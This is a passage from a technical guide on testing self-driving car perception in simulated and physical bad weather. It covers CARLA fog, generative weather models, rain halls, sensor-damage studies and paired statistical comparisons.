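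CARLA's lidar has a setting for atmospheric attenuation, but it reproduces only part of the effect of fog. The tester has to set it on the sensor, separately from the weather. CARLA computes intensity as exp(−a·d), with a default a of 0.004 per metre, and counts the distance d only once although the pulse travels it twice. For fog with 50 m visibility, the tester therefore has to enter 0.12, twice the extinction coefficient. At 30 m this correctly leaves 2.7 percent of the intensity. But with the default settings, the sensor deletes at most 40 percent of the points for being weak, and it never adds false echoes from droplets. A pedestrian with 100 points would keep about 61 of them, whereas the statistical fog model of Teufel and colleagues leaves between one and four in place.

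The shapes can be wrong as well. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) reports that CARLA's lidar and radar by default use a low-resolution outline of each moving vehicle, which the researchers had to adapt so that laser pulses could pass through the windows. *ReFineR* (2026) reports that the lidar missed some objects and buildings altogether, so the researchers picked ten usable images from each sequence by hand. If the missing object is a pedestrian, the fog will seem to have caused a missed detection that was actually the simulator's fault. Running the same scene in clear air reveals the error, because the pedestrian's points are missing there too.

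The simulated weather in camera images also needs checking. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) compared rain in CARLA 0.9.14 with a photograph of real heavy rain, found the simulated streaks far too pronounced, and replaced them with thinner, paler ones.

Even exact labels can be unsuitable, because the engine also lists objects that no sensor could detect, such as a pedestrian behind a wall. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) calls the labels for such objects "ghost boxes" and removes them by comparing the camera image with the segmentation image pixel by pixel.

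### FogDrive

*FogDrive* avoids CARLA's weather by adding fog to clear CARLA scenes afterwards. Its 666 scenes, half of them at night, last 20 seconds each and come from six CARLA towns. Every scene has four aligned versions, one clear and three with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. *FogDrive* adds fog to the camera images with Koschmieder's law and to the lidar data with the program of Hahner and colleagues, using the same extinction coefficients for both. It leaves the radar data unchanged.

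A vehicle within 100 m gets a label if at least five points from a labelling lidar hit it. The labels are the same in all four versions, so a vehicle completely hidden by fog still counts as a miss. An audit of 8,096 images compared the labels with the output of CARLA's segmentation camera. The labels included at least 99 percent of the vehicles within about 40 m but only 88 percent overall, because distant vehicles returned too few points.

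The main image experiment measured the mean average precision, in percent, of YOLOv8, a widely used detector. "Dehazing" here means a method from 2009 that raises an image's contrast before a detector trained on clear images processes it.

| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Same, with dehazing | Trained on fog of this density |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 69.2 | – | – |
| 165 m | 56.1 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
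| 100 m | 45.9 | 55.7 | 71.6 |
| 50 m | 27.2 | 43.8 | 64.7 |

In the second column, only the fog changes from row to row, and the detector loses 61 percent of its score at 50 m. Training on fog recovers nearly all of the lost score, and at 100 m the detector does better than in clear air. *FogDrive* attributes this to the fog hiding distracting background while leaving the labelled vehicles visible. Another possible reason is that the computed fog is uniform, so the detector can infer each object's distance from it, which would be harder in real, drifting fog.

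A modern dehazing network, fine-tuned on the dataset, restored the images far more faithfully than the 2009 method, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio 10 to 13 dB higher, but this did not improve detection. Similarity to a clear image is therefore a poor measure of how useful an image is to a detector, and the same applies to realism scores for generated weather.

For 3D detection, training on a mixture of fog densities gave the best average precision in five of six comparisons, though often by only one or two percentage points. The researchers also reported each detector's results from the training stage that scored best on the test data, so the ranking is less certain than the drop in precision in dense fog. In that fog, the lidar returned almost nothing beyond about 36 m, barely more than the 32 m the town car needs.

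In FogDrive, adding radar to camera and lidar improved the score by about one percentage point at every fog density. Yazgan and colleagues had gained 27 points by adding radar to lidar in simulated fog. Neither simulation degraded the radar. Yazgan and colleagues trained their detectors only in clear weather, whereas the training in FogDrive included fog. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and it suggests that a sensor's benefit in simulation depends as much on the training as on the weather.

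FogDrive labels no pedestrians, so it cannot be used to measure how well the town car detects them. It is also a fixed set of recordings in which CARLA's traffic software drives the car, so a detector's output cannot affect how the car drives. A tester who wants the car to brake in response to the detector has to run the simulator live and degrade each frame as it appears.

### Reconstructed drives

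A drive reconstructed from recordings looks more like the actual street than a game engine's model does. The reconstruction can be a *radiance field*, which is a function, usually a neural network, that gives the colour and density of every point in space. Another method, *Gaussian splatting*, describes the scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs. In both cases, software adjusts the description until its rendered views match the recorded images. It can then render views from positions where the recording car never was, so the town car can depart from the recorded drive, for example by braking. The reconstruction also provides distances, which the tester can use to simulate fog with a known visibility.

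*AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses of this approach. Fitting a single clip can take up to an hour. The methods work best when nothing moves, and they often get the shapes of moving vehicles and pedestrians wrong, which is a problem when the test is about a pedestrian. The original lighting also remains in the colours. For example, WeatherEdit, a program that adds weather to a reconstructed scene, left the hard shadows of a sunny day under its fog, rain and snow. Liu and colleagues are promoting a competing method, and in their own comparison they credit WeatherEdit and another recent program, RainyGS, with handling moving scenes, so movement may be less of an obstacle than they suggest.

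The labels come from the annotations of the original drive and stay valid as long as the reconstruction puts each object where it was. According to Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, Gaussian splatting breaks down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because no camera recorded the missing surfaces. This matters a good deal if the town car swerves around the pedestrian, but hardly at all if it brakes in its lane.

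### AutoWeather4D

AutoWeather4D adds weather to a recorded video without the slow fitting. It uses neural networks to estimate the distance, orientation, colour and roughness of the surface at every pixel, and converts the distances to metres using lidar points or the camera's known height. It then applies graphics formulas in two passes to add the weather.

The first pass adds snow to upward-facing surfaces and puddles to the road, and hides raindrops that fall behind nearer objects. The second pass recalculates the light, treating street lamps and headlights as spotlights with positions in space and dimming each object in fog according to its distance. Finally, a video diffusion model, which generates video by removing noise step by step, redraws the fine texture so that the result resembles camera footage. It starts from the rendered video and has to follow its edges. Because formulas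 generate the weather, the method needs no footage of the same street in good and bad weather.

Liu and colleagues used AutoWeather4D to convert 120 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset to rain, snow, fog and night. To measure fidelity to the scene, they ran a 3D detector on the converted videos and compared its vehicle boxes with the original annotations. The overlap averaged 0.915, against 0.913 for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a purely generative model, so the explicit geometry made almost no difference on this measure. AutoWeather4D had a clearer lead, 0.871 to 0.837, when they compared each vehicle's appearance before and after conversion. Twelve people compared pairs of videos for realism and steadiness, and AutoWeather4D had the highest win rate, 83 percent.

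The overlap score is hard to interpret for a degradation test. If a detector finds the vehicles in fog nearly as well as before, the scene may be intact, or the fog may be too thin to affect detection. The score also covers vehicles but not pedestrians, who are smaller and easier to lose.

Liu and colleagues then trained a segmentation network on 6,480 converted frames. Its mean intersection over union on real photographs of bad weather rose by a relative 1.2 percent, to 49.8 percent. They call the gain marginal and present it only as evidence that the conversion preserved the geometry.

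The most useful feature for testers is probably the numerical fog density setting, which they can raise in small steps. But the diffusion model redraws the frame after the fog formula is applied, so the contrast in the final video may no longer match the chosen density. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that heavy fog conflicts with preserving the distant background, and that balancing the two needs careful calibration. Splashes from passing vehicles also remain difficult.

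### RealWeather

Formulas describe fog well and tyre spray badly, so it is tempting to learn weather from real footage. The obstacle is that nobody can film the same traffic twice, once in sunshine and once in snow. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, produce the missing half of each pair artificially:

1. They take a real video of rain, snow or fog. An image editor turns its first frame into a clear day, and an existing video model extends this look to the rest of the clip, guided by edges, distances and object outlines. The weather network learns to turn the artificial clear video back into the real one.
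2. The network converts real clear videos to bad weather. From these pairs it also learns the reverse, how to remove weather.
3. With this new ability, it produces more natural clear versions of the original bad-weather videos and trains on them again.

In each step the network's target is real footage and only the input is artificial, so the network learns to reproduce moving wipers, splashing tyres and reflections. A further stage of training rewards it for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in the same pixels after the conversion.

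However, the method may make fog too mild. The image editor is instructed not to invent buildings in areas that the fog had hidden and to show plain sky there, which is sensible because the true buildings are unknown. But the clear and foggy images then show the same objects, so the network gets few examples of fog hiding something that was visible in clear air. A detector tested on this fog could pass too easily.

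Ning and colleagues converted 100 clear videos to fog, rain and snow, then showed a vision-language model real driving videos as examples and asked it to rate the results for realism from 1 to 5. RealWeather averaged 4.99, and the next two methods averaged 4.82 and 4.68. A score this close to the maximum leaves little room to detect faults. Under the instructions for fog, a video scores higher if distant objects fade more than near ones, but the instructions don't include a check of whether the visibility is 50 m or 150 m.

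Ning and colleagues measured fidelity by structural change, where lower is better. RealWeather scored 0.04 and a general video editor 0.01, but the editor scored only 2.24 for realism, so it had preserved the scene largely by not adding the weather. They also report the overlap of object outlines, which rose from 0.54 to 0.69 with the final stage of training. If the outlines are equal in size, 0.69 means that about 18 percent of each lies outside the other. The average doesn't show whether many outlines shifted slightly or a few pedestrians disappeared. Ning and colleagues consider such overlaps unreliable between clear and bad weather, because the weather changes what the outlining software can find.

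With RealWeather, the tester sets the strength of the weather in words but can't specify where snow should lie or puddles should form. Like AutoWeather4D, it converts a finished video, so the car can't brake in response to the added snow.

### World models with camera and lidar

A driving *world model* generates the next moments of a scene in response to the car's actions, so in principle a test can change the road and still let the car act. Waymo announced such a model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for interactive 3D environments, and produces camera images and lidar data in the form Waymo's own sensors deliver.

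Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can prescribe how the car drives, for example to find out what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can change the layout, including traffic lights and other road users. They can also describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. The published examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a snow-covered tropical street, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Few recordings of such scenes exist, and no fog formula could produce them. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

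The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations, so it is unclear whether the results are accurate enough for a test. The flood scene shows that the model can depict standing water, but a tester would also need to know whether the lidar returns from that water resemble those from a real flood.

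*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) illustrates what such a check can find. It used NVIDIA's Cosmos models to generate lidar data for one highway scene, changing only the sentence that described the weather. In sunshine, 58.7 percent of the beams returned an echo. Rain reduced this to 43.4 percent, with fewer echoes from the road surface near the car. Fog reduced it to 47.8 percent, mainly by removing echoes from beyond 50 m. Both patterns are physically plausible, and CARLA's default lidar would not reproduce them.

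In this scene, the severity of the simulated weather did not match its name. Drizzle and a hurricane each removed 18 to 19 percent of the returns, while plain rain removed 26 percent. The average intensity also rose in fog, although fog weakens every echo. That may be harmless, because losing the weakest echoes raises the average. To check, the tester would have to compare the intensity of each point that returned an echo in both versions.

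### When the label is wrong

A game engine draws a pedestrian because its list of objects contains one, whereas a generative model draws whatever its training makes plausible at that spot. The label stays unchanged in a separate file, so the generated image and its label can fail to match in several ways.

- *The model erases the pedestrian.* The system under test then gets a miss for failing to detect nobody, which is a false alarm.
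- *The model moves the pedestrian.* With the camera from the earlier examples, mounted 1.5 m above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 30 m away appear 50 pixels below the horizon. If the model draws them 5 pixels higher, the pedestrian seems to stand 33 m away. The error uses up nearly all of the town car's 3.8 m margin.
- *The model invents a pedestrian.* A correct detection then counts as a phantom, and a miss goes unrecorded.
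- *The model draws the pedestrian too clearly.* It may turn a faint grey shape into a recognisable person, because its training videos contain many recognisable people. Here the label is correct and the test is too easy, which leads to false confidence.

Small error rates in the generator matter because good detectors also make few errors. Suppose the generator erases the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 scenes, and the detector misses 10 of the remaining 980. The test reports 30 misses, but the generator caused two thirds of them.

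Relabelling the generated video with another detector makes this worse. Any pedestrian that detector misses gets no label, so the test leaves out the hardest cases.

Errors in simulated fog are hard to recognise because fog is supposed to hide people. If no pedestrian is visible in a single frame, the simulation of dense fog may have succeeded or failed.

### Checking generated scenes

The tester can check whether the fog has hidden a pedestrian or the model has erased them by comparing the pedestrian with another object at the same distance. Fog with a visibility of 50 m leaves both the pedestrian's coat and a parked car with 17 percent of their contrast at 30 m. If the car keeps this much and the coat keeps none, the model has probably removed the pedestrian.

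It also helps to generate the scene once with clear weather as the target. The outlines of objects before and after should then match closely because no weather obscures them, and any missing object is one the generator removed. A stronger prompt may still change or remove objects that survived this test, so the tester should repeat the comparison in bad weather for nearby objects, which should remain visible. For checking object positions, the lidar points from the original drive are a better reference than a second estimate from the generated image.

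Human reviewers can catch errors that these measurements miss. They should see the original and generated frames side by side, with the label drawn in, and answer whether the pedestrian is still there, in the same place, and whether anyone new has appeared. In dense fog, they also need a version with enhanced contrast. They should review a random sample of the passed runs as well as the failed runs, because a wrong label can cause a false pass as well as a false failure. If they find no wrong label in 300 randomly chosen scenes, the true rate of wrong labels is probably below 1 percent (with 95 percent confidence). This may not be good enough for testing a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the labels remain doubtful, the tester can instead check only whether the detector's output stays consistent between versions of a scene, which is called metamorphic testing.

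"Heavy fog" in a prompt has no value in metres, but the tester can estimate one from the result. Suppose the difference in brightness between a lane marking and the asphalt was 80 in the original video, both 20 m and 40 m ahead. In the generated fog it is 44 at 20 m and 24 at 40 m. The extinction coefficient is then

β = ln(44/24) / (40 − 20) = 0.030 per metre,

which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 m. As with computed fog, the brightness values should come from before the camera's tone curve. Two distances always give an answer, so the tester should measure at five or six. If the logarithms of the contrast don't lie near a straight line, the picture has no single visibility, and the scene doesn't belong on a degradation curve.

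Rain and snow are harder to grade, because a picture of a wet road doesn't show whether rain is falling at 2 or 20 mm/h. Generated rain can show that reflections confuse the town car's detector, but not whether they would do so in rain below 7.6 mm/h, the limit of the car's operational design domain.

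## Artificial rain, fog chambers and deliberately damaged sensors

In a rain hall, unlike in a generated video, the tester can measure how hard it is raining. The car stands or drives under rows of nozzles that produce artificial rain, and its cameras, lidar and radar record the scene through their own optics, electronics and software. Tests with deliberate damage also use a real sensor and imitate only the scratches or dirt.

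Physical tests remove much of the guesswork in computed rain and fog. The real hardware selects between lidar echoes and adjusts the camera's exposure, so testers don't have to make assumptions about either process. They still need to know how closely the water or dirt resembles what the car will encounter on the road.

### Rain halls and fog chambers

CARISSMA, a test centre of the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt (THI) in Germany, has an outdoor rain field that produces up to about 104 mm/h. According to THI's *Sensor simulation with a focus on weather conditions*, the centre also has an indoor rain unit, which its engineers checked against measurements in natural rain. The French public agency Cerema runs PAVIN, an enclosed platform for fog and rain. Jtown, a site of the Japan Automobile Research Institute, combines rain of 30, 50 or 80 mm/h with fog, artificial sunlight and street lighting.

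The European project ROADVIEW, which develops automated driving for harsh weather, needed both European sites, PAVIN and CARISSMA, for its sensor recordings. ROADVIEW's *REHEARSE* reports that PAVIN produces heavier rain than CARISSMA, but over shorter distances.

A fog chamber fills with fine droplets until the visibility falls to the required value. A transmissometer sends a beam of light across a known length of fog and measures how much arrives. If 30 percent of the light gets through 20 m of fog, the extinction coefficient is ln(1/0.3)/20 = 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 50 m. The tester can therefore specify chamber fog in the same unit as computed fog.

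### Why drop size and speed matter

Rain is harder to specify because, as the earlier example of 1 mm and 2 mm drops showed, the same rate in mm/h can remove different amounts of light. If all drops have the same diameter D and fall at speed v, a cubic metre of air contains N = R/(v·πD³/6) of them at a rain rate R, and the extinction coefficient is

β = 2·N·πD²/4 = 3R/(D·v).

Small, slow drops therefore degrade perception much more than large, fast ones at the same rain rate. The table applies the formula to rain of 10 mm/h.

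| Drop diameter | Fall speed | β per metre | Lidar echo left at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 6.5 m/s | 0.0006 | 96% |
| 1 mm | 4 m/s | 0.0021 | 88% |
| 0.5 mm | 2 m/s | 0.0083 | 61% |

A nozzle that produces a fine spray can deliver the correct rainfall rate in millimetres per hour but expose the lidar to conditions closer to thin fog than to rain.

Testers measure drop size and speed with a disdrometer. In the laser type, each drop crosses a thin sheet of light, and the instrument calculates the drop's size from how much light it blocks and its speed from how long the shadow lasts. It then counts the drops in each cell of a grid, for example one with 32 size classes and 32 speed classes. Larger drops fall faster in natural rain, so the counts form a rising band across the grid.

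*Weather Characterization* (2025), a report on the artificial weather at Virginia Tech's Smart Roads test track, describes such measurements with a vehicle-mounted disdrometer. The drop sizes varied and partly differed from those of natural rain. The drops also fell too slowly, which the report attributes to the fall height of only 10 m. The height probably explains the low speed of only the largest drops. Starting from rest, a 2 mm drop comes within 1 percent of its final speed in 10 m, and a 5 mm drop reaches about 95 percent. The spray or the wind may therefore also have contributed.

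Kinks in the track's hoses changed the flow of water, and operators got more consistent rain when they set the towers by pressure than by eye. The disdrometer's software had to assume a density for the artificial snow, so it was hard to convert the measured water content into snow depth.

### Set rainfall and measured rainfall

The number on the control panel is often wrong. ROADVIEW measured the rain at CARISSMA's outdoor field and at PAVIN, and *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* reports the results:

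| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured mean (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

Most of these errors lead to false confidence. A car that passes at CARISSMA's setting of 50 has coped with only 31 mm/h. No single correction factor would fix this, because the shortfall grows with the setting. To test the town car at 20 mm/h, well outside its domain, the tester would have to interpolate between the measured values and choose a setting of about 30.

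These settings also suit the town car poorly, because its domain ends at 7.6 mm/h. The lowest value measured at CARISSMA is above that limit, and Jtown's published settings start at four times it. Testers can use such rain to see how the car behaves outside its domain, but the tests at 2 and 7 mm/h need a system that produces lighter rain.

A correct average can still hide the kind of error that the formula for β predicts. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* describes how Montalban and colleagues exposed lidars to artificial rain of 20 to 120 mm/h at Cerema. The number of points on the target fell at medium and high rates, as expected, but partly recovered at 120 mm/h, as if the heaviest rain were easier to see through than lighter rain.

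The equipment explains the reversal, because different rain rates required different nozzles, which changed the drop sizes, the spray pattern and the distribution of water in the chamber. Such a reversal is physically possible. According to the formula, 120 mm/h of 2 mm drops removes slightly less light than 40 mm/h of 1 mm drops. Montalban and colleagues also estimated the rain rate from the water flow and the floor area instead of measuring it. A tester who saw only the nominal rates might conclude that the lidar works better in a cloudburst than in ordinary heavy rain.

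### Equivalent rainfall along a path

Rain also varies from place to place within a hall, so conditions change as a car moves. The method in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* therefore rates whole test paths. For each path, it assesses which natural rain the artificial rain best represents, and how well.

The artificial rain is compared with two sets of reference data. The first is a library of more than 10,000 one-minute disdrometer samples, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China, in rain of up to 20 mm/h. It is used to check whether the artificial drops are realistic. The second, RainSense, contains 728 recordings by lidar, camera and radar in real rain over the same range of intensities, with dummies standing 20 and 40 m away. It is used to check whether a sensor responds to the artificial rain as it would to natural rain.

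The researchers measured the rain at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long, under three nozzles. The points formed five parallel paths of nine points each, and the researchers later added a sixth path by interpolation. The method then produces three values for each path.

1. *Realism score.* At every point, the program compares the grid of drop sizes and speeds with the average grid of natural rain of similar intensity. It lowers the score for drops that natural rain doesn't contain and for cells with very different counts. The average along the path gives the path's score, after a second comparison with natural rain of the path's equivalent intensity.
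2. *Equivalent rainfall.* This is the average rain rate along the path, in which realistic points count for more. If three points have rates of 8, 10 and 18 mm/h and realism scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the plain average is 12 mm/h but the equivalent rainfall is 9.7.
3. *Uncertainty band.* The band starts from the variation in rain rate along the path. It widens if the drops are unrealistic, and again if the lidar's view of a dummy at 20 m falls outside the range recorded in real rain. The program checks both the number of points on the dummy and their mean reflectivity.

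The researchers ran the hall at its setting for drizzle, with these results:

| Path | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

The "drizzle" thus ranged from 5 to 13 mm/h, and on five of the six paths it was heavy rain in BSI's classes. Paths II and III, nearest the centre of the spray, had the most water, and their drops were the least natural. The drops on path V were the most natural, but the lidar received more points from the dummy there than in comparable real rain, so a test on that path would be too easy. The researchers prefer paths IV and VI, which have steady rain, moderate realism and a lidar response closer to that in real rain.

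The choice seems sound, but the bands are narrower than the measurements support. The ± 0.31 on path IV is the uncertainty of an average, and the rain varied along the path with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. Nine independent measurements with that spread would give a standard error of about 0.6 before any widening. The published value before widening is 0.18, presumably because the calculation counts interpolated points as further measurements.

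The weighting also has a weakness, because unrealistic points count for less in the equivalent rainfall even though the laser beam still passes through the water at those points. The dummy also stood 20 m from the lidar, while the measured area was 7.2 m long, so most of the beam's path was unmeasured.

The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary measure of uniformity would have selected the same two paths. The new method is mainly useful for showing why the other paths are unsuitable, and path V is the best example. But the method's reference data stop at 20 mm/h, so it cannot yet be used to assess rain at Jtown's settings.

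### Imitating years of wear

*Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a Virginia Tech study for NHTSA, examined scratches and bad repairs, which, unlike weather, stay with a car for years. The average car on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021, and more than 90 percent of new models in 2019 had at least one driver-assistance feature.

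Stowe and colleagues compiled a list of degradations from the literature, interviews with manufacturers and suppliers, and their own experience. They then searched repair shops and junkyards for real examples. These were too few and too similar, so they made their own and deliberately went beyond the damage they had found.

They applied each imitation to a transparent acrylic sheet for cameras and lidars, or to a polyethylene panel for radars, and placed the sheet or panel in front of the sensor, so they could move the same damage from one sensor to the next. They first checked that sensor readings through these substitute materials were statistically indistinguishable from readings through original windscreens and bumpers.

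The first round tested extreme versions of the degradations with everything stationary. The targets were a traffic cone, a speed sign, a car and a pedestrian at 20, 40 and 60 m. The researchers calculated how much each degradation changed the sensor's readings and how similar it was to the others. They kept five for the optical sensors and five for radar. For example, they left out body filler alone, which ranked fourth for radar, because filler with metal mesh had a similar effect.

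They then made graded versions of the ten:

| Material | What it imitates | Low, medium and high severity |
|---|---|---|
| Sandblasted acrylic | pitting and scratches | 1, 5, 10 passes |
| Silicone sealant | tree sap | 0.5, 1, 2 mm thick |
| Vapour from plastic | film on the windscreen | 6, 29, 161 cm² of plastic |
| Window tint | discolouration | 35, 20, 5% of light transmitted |
| Shellac | hardened coating | 3, 6, 12 coats |
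| Blacktop sealant | road tar and grime | 3, 5, 6 mm thick |
| Body filler over aluminium mesh | bad bumper repair | just below the mesh, level with it, 3 mm above |
| Epoxy | repair material | 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 mm thick |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | repair material | 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 mm thick |
| Spruce needles | debris at the bumper | about 8 to 64 pieces per 13 cm, in four steps |

Another laboratory can reproduce these procedures, and the results can show which kinds of damage seriously impair a sensor. But nobody knows how many years of driving correspond to five passes of sandblasting, so the results cannot show when a typical car will reach that state.

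The study dropped the pedestrian after the first round because the lidar echo from the pedestrian's clothing was too weak. That made the remaining tests easier to analyse but removed the target that matters most for the town car.

Stowe and colleagues tested misalignment separately by moving a camera from one sedan to another of similar size. The new windscreen tilted the camera by a few degrees, and the camera's height changed by a few centimetres. The camera then placed a parked car several metres from its true position and detected it later than it had in the first sedan.

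### What the sensors recorded

For the moving tests, the researchers mounted the sensors on the roof of a 2010 Chevrolet Impala and used a second Impala as the target. They counted two cameras, five radars and four lidars, although two of the "radars" are the near and far data from one device. They analyzed results from only one camera because the other produced more raw data than the project could process.

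The test car either followed the moving target, closing the gap and then falling back, or swerved within its lane towards the parked target. Satellite positioning accurate to about 10 cm gave the true positions of both cars.

With heavy sandblasting, the most expensive lidar, a 128-beam model, lost nearly all of its points on the target. At 13 m, the count fell from 2,050 through clean air to 62 through the most heavily sandblasted sheet, and the mean intensity fell from 24.1 to 4.9. At that distance, 62 points may still be enough to recognise a car, but a pedestrian is much smaller, and the count falls quickly with distance.

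Point counts fell less consistently as the sealant got thicker. A solid-state lidar, which has no spinning parts, received 495 points at 13 m when undamaged, 428 with a thin layer of sealant, 454 with a medium one and 303 with a thick one. In another comparison, the same lidar received 666 points when undamaged at the same distance. The two undamaged counts differ by more than the thin layer's apparent effect, so the study doesn't establish that a thin layer does any harm.

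These tests would benefit from a routine used in outdoor testing. TechWorks' *Why are we testing perception sensors in winter conditions* (2025) describes a Scottish winter campaign in which engineers keep sensors and targets still and record a clear-weather reference before and after each spell of bad weather. The difference between the two references shows how much the measurement drifts without any degradation.

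The camera, which reported finished detections instead of raw images, usually kept its maximum range. The thinnest layer of sealant shortened that range in both high-speed tests, and the lightest film of plastic vapour did so in one of them. Shellac had the largest effect. In three of the four driving tests, even three coats, the mildest severity tested, prevented the camera from detecting the car at all. All three severities therefore gave the same result, and the threshold must lie below three coats.

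Steel-reinforced epoxy and filler with mesh caused the clearest radar losses. The mesh affected the 24 GHz radars more than the 77 GHz ones because radio waves hardly pass through holes smaller than their wavelength. The holes are 3 to 4 mm wide, while the wavelength is 12.5 mm at 24 GHz and 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. Both 24 GHz radars also had difficulty tracking the parked car during the swerving test with no test material in front of them, so a lost target in that test is weak evidence that a particular type of damage was responsible.

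### Damage that seemed to help

Some damage appeared to improve the measurements. The position error of one 24 GHz radar fell as the layer of body filler over the mesh thickened. In another test, the thickest layer produced more detections of the target than the thinner ones. Spruce needles raised the same radar's mean echo strength by about 14 decibels, a factor of 25.

Stowe and colleagues suspect that the damage filters out weak signals and leaves only those from the most prominent parts of the target. Suppose a radar receives three echoes with strengths of 10, 2 and 1, which average 4.3. If dirt halves all three and the two weaker ones fall below the detection threshold, the average rises to 5, the strength of the one remaining echo, even though every echo is weaker. Testers should therefore report the number of detections alongside their average quality.

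The analysis also made the sensors' task easier. For sensors that deliver points, the researchers used the satellite position to draw a box around the target, 1.8 times its size, and counted only the points inside. Software on the road has no such box, so when few points are left, it may miss the car or confuse it with something else, even though the remaining points are accurate.

The sealant may have had a different, optical effect. Its surface curves slightly, especially near the edges, so it can act as a lens and direct more of the laser light back to the sensor. Stowe and colleagues observed signs of a stronger return in some cases. But the lens also bends the beam, so a stronger return can come from the wrong direction.

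### Three production cars

The final tests used three production cars running their own software. Each combined a front radar with a windscreen camera. The researchers mounted the damaged panels in front of the radar, left the camera clear and drove at 40 km/h towards a soft dummy car. They recorded whether each car gave a collision warning and whether it braked.

Cars 2 and 3 warned and braked with all 15 radar panels. Car 1 failed with 6 of the 14 used with it: the two thicker layers of blacktop, both of the steel-epoxy panels tested, the thickest filler over mesh, and the densest spruce needles. The system always either detected the stopped car and both warned and braked, or did neither.

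Stowe and colleagues found that some systems shut down, some performed worse and others showed no change, across all the features they tested, including cruise control and lane keeping. The differences come from how each car processes its signals and how much it relies on a second sensor. Manufacturers had told them in interviews that a driver-assistance system switches itself off when its self-check detects degraded performance, because the driver remains responsible. This is reasonable if the driver learns of the shutdown in time. The town car drives itself, so a shutdown also has to bring it safely to a stop.

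The results for cars 2 and 3 were unchanged, probably because both cars relied on the clear camera. Car 2 displayed no error during the collision tests, so its owner could drive for months with a blocked radar and notice nothing until fog or glare disabled the camera too. Such a car will pass a test that damages only one sensor at a time.

### Short halls, slow cars and single disturbances

The size of the hall limits tests with moving cars. THI has planned rain and fog simulators that are each 50 m long. The town car has to detect the pedestrian from 30 m away, which leaves 20 m of driving before that point, or 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h. The car can't reach that speed within those 20 m, because accelerating at 3 m/s² takes 32 m. The tester can let the car enter the hall already at 50 km/h, or keep it still and measure only detection.

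When a car is parked in still air, hardly any rain hits the vertical cover of its lidar. At 50 km/h, the car drives into the rain, and with 2 mm drops the cover collects about twice as much water per square metre as the ground does. A lidar on a parked car can therefore pass a test in 20 mm/h of rain with an almost dry cover, so the tester needs a fan or a separate spray to wet it realistically.

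Low speeds make the vehicle tests easier as well. Virginia Tech's safety committee recommended the lowest speed at which each feature worked, although the US procedure for emergency braking includes tests at up to 80 km/h. By the wet-road formula, a car needs 60 m to stop from 80 km/h but only 18 m from 40 km/h. A dirty radar that detects the dummy car only within 40 m would therefore pass at 40 km/h and fail at 80 km/h.

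The Virginia Tech study also excluded rain and lighting, because they are temporary. But a scratched cover may hold water differently from a smooth one, and low sun makes scratches far more visible to a camera. Jtown's equipment could already combine rain, artificial sun and street lighting, and the damaged sheets are portable. A useful next test for the town car would place a sandblasted sheet in front of the lidar and the camera in measured rain, with a pedestrian dummy 30 m away.

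## Running the test and counting failures

Once a tester can produce fog of known visibility, they still have to decide which runs to make and how to count the results. It makes sense to start in clear air, increase one degradation from none to total, combine degradations, and only then search for the worst cases. Without a clear-air baseline, the search will turn up failures unrelated to fog.

### The baseline and paired runs

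The clear-air runs show which scenes the town car fails even without degradation. In one experiment in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, a simulated car running the open-source driving software Apollo approached a pedestrian standing in the road. The researchers added errors to the pedestrian's reported position, but the car failed even when the errors were small or absent. The weakness was in the driving software, but a tester who had run only the degraded versions would have blamed perception.

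Each foggy run should therefore have a clear twin with the same street, pedestrian and random numbers. Suppose 300 such pairs give these invented results:

| | Passes in fog | Fails in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in clear air | 223 | 15 |
| Fails in clear air | 2 | 60 |

The failure rate rises from 20.7 percent in clear air to 25 percent in fog, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. If the tester had used different scenes for the two conditions, the standard error of this difference would be 3.4 points, and chance could easily explain it. With pairs, the 283 scenes that gave the same result twice cancel out. For b scenes that fail only in fog and c that fail only in clear air, out of n, the standard error is

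√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(17 − 169/300) / 300,

or 1.4 points, so the effect of the fog is clear.

Fog may have hidden a distracting background in the two scenes that fail only in clear air, but the simulator may also give different results when it repeats the same run. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this non-determinism and distinguish it from the sim-to-real gap, although it makes the gap harder to measure. It can come from the timing between programs or from random traffic. Fixing the random seeds and time steps reduces it.

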